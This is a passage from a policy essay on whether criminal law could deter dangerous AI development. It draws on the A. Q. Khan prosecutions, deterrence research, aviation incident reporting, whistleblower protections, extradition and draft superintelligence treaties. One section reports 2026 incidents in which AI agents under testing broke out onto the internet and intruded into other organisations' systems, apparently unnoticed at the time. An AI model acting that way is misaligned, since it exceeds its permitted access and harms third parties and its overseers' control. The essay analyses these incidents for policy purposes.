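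The German case against Lerch shows how hard it is to collect evidence from several countries. Switzerland extradited him on condition that Germany drop a treason charge. A court threw out his first trial in 2006 after finding that the government had withheld documents (DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*). Malaysia wouldn't let Tahir travel to testify and sent a written statement instead, which was useless because defendants in Germany have the right to question witnesses. South Africa refused to send two of Lerch's associates. Prosecutors couldn't prove that he knew he was working on a Libyan bomb, so they dropped a charge that carried up to 15 years and accepted a guilty plea to illegal exports. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reported that, with credit for his time in custody, he was unlikely to return to prison.

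The Swiss government nearly destroyed its own case against the Tinners. The United States lobbied hard against a trial because it would expose the CIA's work. In 2007 the Swiss cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of the evidence, about 900,000 files. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that officials had overlooked and agreed a plea bargain with the family. The judges reluctantly accepted it in 2012 because a full trial might have collapsed, though they thought the sentences, about a fifth of the maximum, were too low. They also found that the Tinners had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir, but they couldn't establish where the money went because most of the financial records were gone.

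South Africa got its convictions by making deals. The South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2007) announced that Wisser had pleaded guilty to seven counts, agreed to cooperate, and given up €2.8 million and 6 million rand. BASIC's *Singing about Dr Khan in South Africa* quotes an official saying that Wisser would go to jail for about ten years if he didn't reveal everything he knew. This was probably a reasonable trade, because governments still needed to learn what the network had sold and to whom. But a man who had spent years helping two nuclear weapons programmes could avoid prison by cooperating.

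Time's view that governments missed a chance to deter others seems closer to the truth than Albright and Rietz's view that the Swiss convictions send a strong message of deterrence. Most participants in these cases escaped prosecution, and those who were caught could usually bargain.

### The pardon

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. In PBS NewsHour's *Pardon in Pakistan*, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington said the official reasons were that Khan had admitted his crimes and that he was a national icon because his work had helped Pakistan counter India's nuclear weapons. Musharraf called Khan "my hero" and admitted trying to shield him.

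The arms control expert Michael Krepon told PBS that a trial would have brought up the names of army chiefs, prime ministers and presidents. Musharraf ruled out an independent investigation into the military (Southeast Missourian's *Musharraf pardons nuclear scientist in weapons probe*). According to the Pakistani magazine Newsline (2004), the pardon calmed public protests and avoided a trial that would have been politically dangerous for Musharraf.

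Khan's pardon still allowed Pakistan to prosecute him for anything he hadn't confessed, and a government spokesman said it was "not a blanket pardon" (Varma (2004), in *Pardon to A Q Khan conditional*). But in practice it protected him for the rest of his life. Pakistan refused to let inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies question him. In 2008 he withdrew his confession, claiming that the government had known everything and had made him a scapegoat. Albright and Rietz doubt this claim about his dealings with Iran and Libya, which they think he ran without the government's knowledge. Krepon suspected that senior officials had authorised some of the transactions.

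A trial might have settled whether Khan acted alone or for the government. The answer affects which rules he broke. If he acted alone, he was the kind of person Resolution 1540 is meant to stop, but if he acted for the government, the resolution's ban on private weapons work wouldn't apply to him even today.

In September 2004 Pakistan passed an export control law with prison terms of up to 14 years. It could then tell the UN that it had the required legislation. At the time, A. Q. Khan, the country's most famous nuclear smuggler, was under house arrest in Islamabad.

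### When a government protects the suspect

A government can keep a suspect out of court by refusing to hand him over. It can also withhold the witnesses and documents that foreign prosecutors need to convict his partners. Governments other than the suspect's own can obstruct prosecution too. Although the United States did not want to protect Khan's business, it discouraged the Tinners' prosecution to protect its spies. It also avoided pushing Musharraf too hard because it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

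Governments had other ways to act against people they couldn't arrest. Intelligence agencies infiltrated the network, and the search of the ship exposed the network's business with Libya. Pakistan dismissed Khan and confined him to his house. In 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on Khan and a dozen of his associates and their companies, including the Griffins and Tahir, whom no court had convicted (Dawn). Sanctions don't require a trial or extradition, but this also gives innocent people less protection.

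These measures probably did more than the trials to stop the sales, but Iran and North Korea kept the centrifuge technology they had already bought. Punishing Khan more harshly wouldn't have changed that. The equivalent for AI would be a researcher who sells a dangerous model's files to another government and then moves there. That government would have a strong reason to protect him.

### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

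In 1996, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Julian Robinson, a weapons expert at the University of Sussex, began drafting a convention. Their idea was that other countries could arrest a suspect when he travels, even without his own government's help. The two ran the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons. The program published the text in *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) after two meetings of legal experts.

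Suppose a chemist from one country helps a second country make nerve gas, and then goes on holiday in a third. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the first two countries to have laws against what he did, but the second is sponsoring the work and the first may not be interested in prosecuting him. The treaty doesn't require the third country to do anything. The draft convention would require the third country to investigate him and, if the evidence was good enough, prosecute or extradite him. States already have this duty when the suspect is an aircraft hijacker or a torturer.

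The crimes would include knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, building a factory for them, and helping or ordering anyone else to do so. The prosecution wouldn't have to show that anyone had used the weapons, whereas the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat was convicted of complicity in war crimes only after Iraq had used the mustard gas. The draft would allow a defence for people who reasonably believed that their work was legal, but not for those following orders or acting as government officials. Each state would set its own sentences.

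Meselson and Robinson reasoned that a weapons programme always depends on decisions by individuals, so a ban should apply to them as well as to their governments. They thought national laws were too patchy for this, because countries define the crimes differently and usually can't try a foreigner for something he did abroad. They also wanted the whole world to condemn offenders as enemies of humanity, as it once condemned pirates.

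A nuclear version of the convention would have made Khan's business harder to run, because he and his partners met and traded abroad. He might still have avoided prison by staying in Pakistan.

The proposal got some support at first. The Netherlands presented it to an EU working group in January 2002, and later that year the British government said it was ready to see the idea taken forward. Meselson and Robinson hoped the UN could agree on a text within about a year, but formal negotiations never began. The Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* notes that no international law yet makes individuals criminally liable for everything the two weapons conventions prohibit. The International Criminal Court can try people for using such weapons in some circumstances, but not for developing them.

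Since the draft convention never came to a vote, governments didn't have to explain why they weren't adopting it. One likely reason is that it would have exposed their own officials to arrest abroad. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had secretly built copies of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research, and experts disagreed about whether this was legal. Under the draft convention, a foreign prosecutor might have charged the scientists involved.

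Governments were also growing warier of trying foreigners for crimes committed elsewhere. In 2003 Belgium repealed a law that allowed such trials for war crimes, after people used it to file complaints against American and Israeli leaders and the United States threatened to move NATO's headquarters out of Brussels. A year later, Resolution 1540 made it easier for governments to act against terrorists and smugglers without putting their own officials at risk of prosecution.

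A similar convention for AI would face these objections, and a purpose-based definition would also suit AI less well. The draft defines biological and chemical weapons largely by purpose, so a vaccine laboratory can keep a dangerous virus that would be illegal in a weapons factory. This works because few people have a peaceful reason to put anthrax in a weapon. AI developers do have peaceful reasons for building more capable models, and the fear is that those models will be dangerous regardless of their developers' intentions. A purpose test would cover someone who used AI to design a pathogen for an attack, but would exempt nearly everyone at a frontier developer.

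## Would the threat of prison make AI development safer?

Hardly anyone in A. Q. Khan's network expected to go to prison, and few did, so its history can't show whether a credible threat of prison would have stopped them. Criminologists have studied the effect of such threats directly, mostly on street criminals and people who don't pay their fines, and less often on company managers. None of these studies cover AI researchers. Researchers who feared prosecution might also report fewer accidents.

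### Being caught and being locked up

In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews decades of this research and identifies five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In one, a randomised trial of people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

Longer sentences did much less to deter crime. California's "three strikes" law threatens people who have two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. The other two studies tested whether offending drops when young Americans become old enough for the adult courts, and neither found a convincing drop. In one of them, young men did think their chance of going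 to jail for stealing a car had risen, by about 5 percentage points on average.

Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. In an earlier review, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) found that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. A review published by NSI (2025) ranks the speed of punishment below certainty but above severity.

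If this holds for AI, the 20-year maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill probably wouldn't deter many more people than a two-year maximum would, and hiring more inspectors would be a better deterrent than longer sentences.

But much of this evidence comes from police patrols, which do less to deter white-collar crime. Nagin notes that robberies rose sharply after German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, while crimes like fraud were less affected. Officers on patrol can't see fraud, and they couldn't see an illegal training run either.

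### What deters managers

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 studies of how laws, penalties and inspections affect corporate crime. The table gives average correlations from studies that measured everything at one point in time. A positive number means that more enforcement went with less crime.

| Measure | Whose offending | Results averaged | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
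|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 | No |
| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.083 | No |
| Regulation, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.095 | Yes |
| Regulation, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.061 | No |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 | Yes |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.114 | Yes |

Even the significant effects are tiny, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. The true effects of punishment may be even smaller, because the less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence. But many of these penalties were mild and many of the studies were crude, so the figures don't prove that a serious threat of prison fails to deter people.

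The same team later reviewed a narrower set of 58 studies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) found that combining several measures consistently deterred both individuals and companies. Among single measures, only regulation had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. The paper recommends regular inspections with some education or cooperation. The evaluation group 3ie has low confidence in this review and high confidence in the team's earlier, more pessimistic one, so the earlier review deserves more weight.

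A few individual studies are better than the average. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection. Injuries there fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Johnson (2020) found that one press release naming a violator improved safety at nearby workplaces about as much as 210 inspections. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to deter AI executives, who care a lot about their reputations.

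There seems to be no equally good study of jailing managers for unsafe workplaces, partly because such sentences are so rare. Don Blankenship, who ran the American coal company Massey Energy, got a year in prison, the maximum for his offence, after an explosion killed 29 miners.

Banking provides a natural experiment in personal liability, although the bankers risked their money rather than their freedom. In the 19th century, some New England states began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for new marriages. Bankers who married after the change therefore had less to lose if their bank failed. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) found that banks run by these men borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This is decent evidence that personal liability makes managers more careful with risks they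 understand.

Britain has gone further since 2016, allowing up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision makes a bank fail. Some people want a similar law for AI, but nobody is known to have been prosecuted under the British one, so it's hard to say what it has achieved.

Most of the evidence on whether prison deters price-fixing cartels comes from what people say. In a 2007 Deloitte survey for the competition regulator, British companies ranked criminal penalties as the best deterrent, ahead of fines. American prosecutors have also described cartels that operated in other countries but stayed out of the United States because the executives feared prison. This evidence is suggestive, but managers may not act as they say they would in a survey, and prosecutors have an interest in saying that prosecution works.

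### How AI researchers differ

A frontier training run needs a large data centre and many staff, so a regulator with access to both could probably catch most violators. AI researchers also have more to lose than most offenders. Nagin points out that someone who is arrested can lose their job and their friends' respect, whatever sentence follows, and that these losses may be far worse than the official penalty. A short sentence or even a public charge might deter a researcher on a very high salary.

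An inspector who can see that a training run is taking place may not be able to tell that someone skipped a test or ignored an alarm. Researchers can also move to a country willing to take them, which makes punishment less certain for those with the most job offers.

Researchers' beliefs about whether a law is justified matter too. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in the 1980s about everyday offences such as speeding. Whether they thought the law was legitimate predicted their behaviour better than whether they expected to be punished. A researcher who thinks AI will cure cancer, or that a less careful rival will build it anyway, may see a ban as a mistake and feel little obligation to obey it.

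Some AI developers would welcome a ban on dangerous training runs. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. People like them would probably obey a ban without much threat of prison. The threat would be needed for the few who wouldn't, and they are the people we have the least evidence about.

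### Pilots and air traffic controllers

On 1 December 1974 a TWA plane hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for such mistakes. The aviation regulator won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence if the pilot reports a violation within ten days, although this protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. Pilots trust NASA partly because it can't punish them.

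Two European countries then changed their approach in opposite directions:

- *Denmark* passed a law in 2001 that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected those who made them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year.
- *The Netherlands* prosecuted controllers over a near miss at Schiphol Airport in 1998, when a plane had to abandon its take-off because another was being towed across the runway. The penalties were trivial, but controllers' incident reports fell by about half.

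Neither case is a controlled experiment. The Danish law made reporting compulsory and safe at the same time, and the Dutch figures come from a single organisation. An increase in reports also doesn't prove that flying became safer. But the changes are large, and they fit what controllers said about their fear of punishment.

Suppose a hypothetical AI company has ten dangerous incidents a year, and its engineers report eight of them. A new criminal law makes everyone more careful, so incidents fall to eight, but the share that engineers report also falls, from 80% to 40%. The company now has about five unreported incidents a year instead of two. A law can therefore reduce accidents and still leave a company knowing less about its most dangerous mistakes, which may make things worse overall if the next incident could be a catastrophe.

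### Doctors and nurses

In December 2017 a nurse in Tennessee, RaDonda Vaught, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught told her superiors straight away. The hospital didn't report the error to state regulators, who learned about it from an anonymous tip the following year. Prosecutors charged Vaught but not the hospital, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She was sentenced to three years' probation. Many nurses concluded that admitting a mistake could get them prosecuted.

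The evidence that medical lawsuits suppress reporting is weaker than doctors tend to think. The law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver (2005) found little support for the idea that doctors would be open about their errors if patients couldn't sue. Doctors also under-report errors in countries with much less litigation, because admitting a mistake is embarrassing and can damage a career. AI engineers presumably have the same reasons to keep quiet, so removing the threat of prosecution wouldn't make them report everything.

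### The L'Aquila trial

In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local technician was predicting a large earthquake, and the government sent experts to discuss the risk on 31 March. Just before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger. He said scientists thought the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed that people should relax with a glass of wine.

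The earthquake struck six days later and killed 309 people. Relatives said that some victims used to sleep outside after a tremor, but had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

Thousands of scientists protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. The judge denied this and said the experts had assessed the risk superficially and gone along with a public message that had no scientific basis. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. The appeal judges thought he was responsible for the reassurance and that the experts hadn't broken the scientific standards of the time. Italy's highest court upheld the ruling a year later.

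The appeal court's distinction seems right, but it took more than five years to reach. The day after the first verdict, the head of the government's expert commission on major risks resigned, saying its members couldn't work in such conditions. A few months later, thousands of people in Tuscany spent a night outdoors after officials passed on a warning of an earthquake that never came. It isn't clear that the trial caused this, but officials who can go to prison for reassuring people have a strong reason to warn them too often.

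A safety researcher who decides whether a model is ready for release is in a similar position. If she could go to prison for a wrong estimate, she might write that she "cannot exclude catastrophic misuse" in every report, which would be true but useless. A law could avoid much of this problem by punishing researchers only for statements they know to be false.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

OpenAI's announcement in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* notes that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed at the time. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic also admitted that it and its testing partner could have taken several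 measures to prevent the incidents or make them less likely.

A prosecutor trying to prove negligence would find that admission useful. Slabe cites two legal analysts who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report its incident. If the incidents had been crimes, a cautious lawyer might have advised Anthropic not to look for more of them.

Meta's disclosure was less voluntary. Mann broke the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, using unnamed sources, before Meta confirmed it. Reuters (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by Irregular, the testing company that had also partnered with Anthropic. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked whether the teams that ran the tests had followed Meta's procedures and, if not, what "accountability measures" had resulted.

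The companies kept disclosing incidents after the states began to investigate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe further disclosures in September, including that agents had breached government websites. This suggests that AI companies can tolerate some legal pressure before they stop publishing. But until then they had faced only subpoenas and civil claims over such incidents, and an engineer who might go to prison has more reason to keep quiet than a company that might pay a fine.

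### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but didn't disclose the specific reasons or link the firings to METR or the attack.

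The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it didn't do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and that senior staff supported the work. He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

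Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and someone can do good safety work and still break the rules. But the letter's concern about other staff is reasonable, because if they don't know which rule the three broke, they can't be sure they aren't breaking it themselves. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI employees were now afraid to speak, and asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

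A vague criminal law could frighten people far more than dismissals like these. But employers can already use dismissal to silence people, and a criminal law that protected those who speak up might help.

### Immunity for prompt reporting

The Danish controllers' case is the best evidence that immunity produces reports. But immunity gives people little reason to report themselves if they don't expect to be caught. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied an American programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. Companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Toffel and Short (2011) found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance. So inspections and immunity seem to work best together.

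An AI version of aviation's protections for incident reporting could cover a company and its staff if they report a dangerous incident within a few days of discovering it, keep the logs and fix the cause. It would not cover deliberately starting an illegal training run. Reports would be harder to keep confidential than in aviation, because people in the industry could easily guess which of the few frontier developers had made one. Immunity from prosecution also wouldn't stop an employer from dismissing the engineer who wrote the report.

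### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees who expose their employers usually suffer for it. In a study of large American corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that 82% of named employee whistleblowers said they had been fired, pushed out or given very different duties. They also found that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

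Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers between 10 and 30% of large penalties. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimate that the program made accounting fraud 12 to 22% less likely at the companies it affected most. This is some of the best evidence that any of these remedies reduces wrongdoing as well as prompting reports.

Whistleblower protections are weaker in AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares in 2024 because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. They explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so they don't help someone who reports a danger that is legal.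 Criminalising some kinds of dangerous AI development would therefore have a useful side effect, because anyone who reported it would be reporting a crime.

California's SB 53 protects some people who report catastrophic risks, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly covers employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, and protects what they tell the authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect what they tell an outside evaluator such as METR, so someone in Korbak's position couldn't count on it. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but an employer's promise is much weaker than a right employees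 can enforce in court.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Since 1993 the United States has automatically spared the first company to confess to a cartel from prosecution, if no investigation is under way and the company meets certain conditions. Its employees are spared too if they cooperate. Employees of the other members can still go to prison, so each company has a reason to confess first. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered jumped after the change and then fell below its old level, as you would expect if the authorities were catching more cartels and fewer were forming. He estimated that the detection rate rose by about 62% and the formation rate fell by about 59%.

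Severe penalties may be more useful here than Nagin's evidence suggests. In laboratory experiments by Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2015), larger fines deterred people from forming cartels even when the authorities had no chance of catching them unaided, because participants feared betrayal.

Offering leniency to the first person who confesses would work well against secret training runs, because dozens of people would know about the run and each would have to trust all the others not to go to the regulator first. But leniency would do little to prevent honest accidents, where nobody is hiding anything and there may be no crime to confess. It could also let a guilty executive escape punishment by confessing before her junior engineer does, unless the law excluded whoever gave the order.

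### Punishing only concealment

In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they hadn't taken any data. A federal agency was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime, but prosecutors did not charge him with failing to prevent the 2016 breach. A judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

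A similar rule for AI would let an engineer admit that her test environment had leaked without risking prison, and would punish the manager who told her to delete the logs. In Tennessee, it would have spared the nurse and exposed the hospital to prosecution. This approach discourages reporting the least, because people can avoid prison by telling the truth.

There is some evidence that compulsory disclosure helps. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) found that American state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. But those laws mostly rely on civil penalties, and nobody seems to have measured what the threat of prison for concealment adds.

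Companies could avoid committing such an offence by keeping no logs that they might later delete, and by never searching old test runs for anything they would have to report. The law would therefore also need to require them to keep records and carry out reviews like Anthropic's. Even then, a company could openly report an enormous risk and carry on without breaking the law, so a regulator would need a separate power to stop the work.

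## Could criminal law work without an international agreement?

An American regulator empowered to stop a training run could do so only in the United States. A company could move abroad to continue the run, and a government that wants the model could build it itself. People who would rely on national criminal law alone have a partial answer to the problem of companies moving, but almost none to the problem of governments building the model themselves.

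### The case for national bans

A global treaty may be unnecessary because so few countries host frontier developers. MIRI, a Californian research institute, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its draft agreement covers only the United States and China because they are far ahead of other countries in AI.

Frontier AI development also depends on few people. MIRI's longer paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and estimates that a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model. The police in a handful of countries could keep track of a few thousand technical staff, whereas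 a drug law has to deter millions of people.

A legislature can also pass a national law quickly, because it doesn't need a rival country's consent and doesn't have to weaken the ban to get it.

The strongest part of the argument is that a country might gain from a ban even if no other country has one. Suppose the United States and China each have a project with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If the United States bans its own project, the risk to Americans falls to 10%. Many people would accept second place in AI for a reduction that large. But if each project carries only a 0.1% risk, the ban lowers the total by about 0.1 percentage points, and an American who fears Chinese dominance may think that is too little to justify falling behind.

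So the case for acting alone is strongest for people who think the danger is very high. But on the same numbers, no American law can reduce the risk below the 10% that comes from China. The real figure might be lower if China relaxed once the United States had stopped, or higher if American researchers went to work there.

Supporters can reply that a country's criminal law can apply to conduct abroad. International law allows a state to prosecute its own nationals for what they do anywhere in the world. The United States already prosecutes Americans who bribe foreign officials or sexually abuse children abroad.

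### A company that moves abroad

Suppose Congress bans unlicensed AI training runs above a certain size and states clearly that the ban covers Americans everywhere, since courts otherwise presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States. A San Francisco company then moves its project to a country with cheap electricity and no such ban, taking 300 staff, 120 of them American citizens.

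The ban mostly stops applying to the other 180 once they leave. Congress could extend it to foreigners with permanent residence, but someone who has moved away for good can give up that status. This is a large gap. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, about as many top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China as in the United States.

The 120 Americans are breaking American law, but American police can't arrest them abroad. The United States has to ask the host country to extradite them, which usually requires a treaty. It has no extradition treaty with China, or with the United Arab Emirates, which is building some very large data centres.

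Extradition treaties normally apply only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, a rule known as dual criminality. In May 2000, a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread around the world from the Philippines and did billions of dollars of damage. Investigators soon identified a suspect, a student called Onel de Guzman. Philippine law didn't yet cover releasing malicious software, so prosecutors dropped the charges and the United States couldn't extradite him. The Philippines passed a suitable law within weeks, but couldn't apply it retroactively.

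In extradition cases, courts compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences, so the lack of a matching law doesn't always prevent extradition. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors said she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, which exposed the bank to penalties for breaking American sanctions. Her lawyers argued that she couldn't be extradited because Canada didn't have the same sanctions. The judge disagreed, because lying to a bank in a way that puts it at risk is fraud in Canada too.

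An AI company that lied to its investors about a secret move might be vulnerable in the same way. A company that was open about its plans probably wouldn't be, since training a large model would be legal in the place it moved to.

Meng's case also shows that a country can face retaliation for helping another country make an arrest. Days after she was arrested, China detained two Canadians and held them until she went home nearly three years later under a deal with American prosecutors. A government might hesitate to arrest a leading AI researcher if it expected similar retaliation.

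Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens, and a country that wanted the company badly enough could give its staff citizenship. Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan, fled Japan in 2019 while awaiting trial for financial crimes and went to Lebanon, where he is a citizen. Japan couldn't get him back, but the United States extradited the two Americans who had smuggled him out, and a Tokyo court sent both to prison.

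The ban would still discourage Americans from moving abroad to do the work, because those who left couldn't come home without risking arrest and would have to avoid countries that had both a similar ban and an extradition treaty with the United States. Most researchers with families and other well-paid options in California would probably stay. Those willing to go would tend to think the danger is exaggerated, so the project abroad might be smaller but also run less carefully.

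Stopping the company from leaving would be easier than getting its staff back. Someone who copies a half-trained model from California to a foreign data centre has done part of the act in California, so Congress could make that export a crime. It could also punish anyone who stayed behind and helped arrange the move.

The project would also need tens of thousands of advanced chips. The United States can restrict exports of the chips it controls, but factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, using Dutch machines. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, it needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules, which they did in 2023. So a country that avoids a formal treaty may still end up negotiating with the few governments whose help it needs.

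### A government that runs the project

The president might decide that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, and hire the company's researchers to continue their work in a military laboratory. Congress might have exempted government work from the ban, as it did for atomic weapons. Even without an exemption, it is hard to see who would prosecute the researchers.

Federal prosecutors answer to an attorney general whom the president appoints and can dismiss, and the president can pardon everyone involved. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. A state prosecutor in California couldn't easily bring charges instead, because federal officers are generally immune from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorises.

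One precedent is the CIA's interrogation of prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. Its officers waterboarded prisoners, although torture was already a federal crime, and Justice Department lawyers had approved the methods in advance. A later administration opened a criminal investigation into the treatment of detainees and closed its last cases in 2012 without charging anyone.

Another country could try to prosecute the researchers, but they might have immunity there as well. International law recognises two kinds:

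- *Personal immunity* protects serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers from foreign courts, whatever they are accused of. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ordered Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister.
- *Functional immunity* protects anyone who acts officially for a state, but only for those official acts. It continues after they leave the job.

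A scientist in a government laboratory would claim functional immunity. The UN's International Law Commission has proposed exceptions for a short list of crimes, including genocide and torture. Building dangerous AI isn't on the list, and some governments dispute even the proposed exceptions. An employee of a private contractor would have a weaker claim to immunity.

Suspects may never need to claim immunity, because they can stay in their own country. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Charges like these publicise what a government is doing, but there is little sign that they stop it.

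A government that relies on criminal law alone, without a treaty, has made no promise that other governments can hold it to. Even a treaty may not be enough, as North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed.

### What draft treaties would do about individuals

Nobody has negotiated a treaty against superintelligence, but campaigners and researchers have written several drafts. Most would bind governments and let each one decide how to deal with its own researchers.

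The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Member countries would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill. They would also put under inspection every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

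Article VIII of that draft forbids members from assisting banned research, and its examples of assistance include funding, teaching and publishing. Under Article IX, each member must penalise researchers who do such work, changing its laws if necessary. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter people. But the article doesn't require extradition or prison sentences, so a government could try to comply with large fines.

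A footnote to Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes much further, suggesting that members might explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". A criminal court would need to know whether this covers only researchers who mean to act at humanity's expense, or anyone who knew the risk and carried on. The narrower reading would cover almost nobody, since people who want to build superintelligence usually think it will benefit everyone.

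Article XII of the draft published with the book lets members take "Protective Actions" against anyone building superintelligence, including states that never joined. These include sabotaging the project with cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, destroying hardware by military force. Members could use these actions against government projects that courts can't prosecute, but doing so could start a war between nuclear powers.

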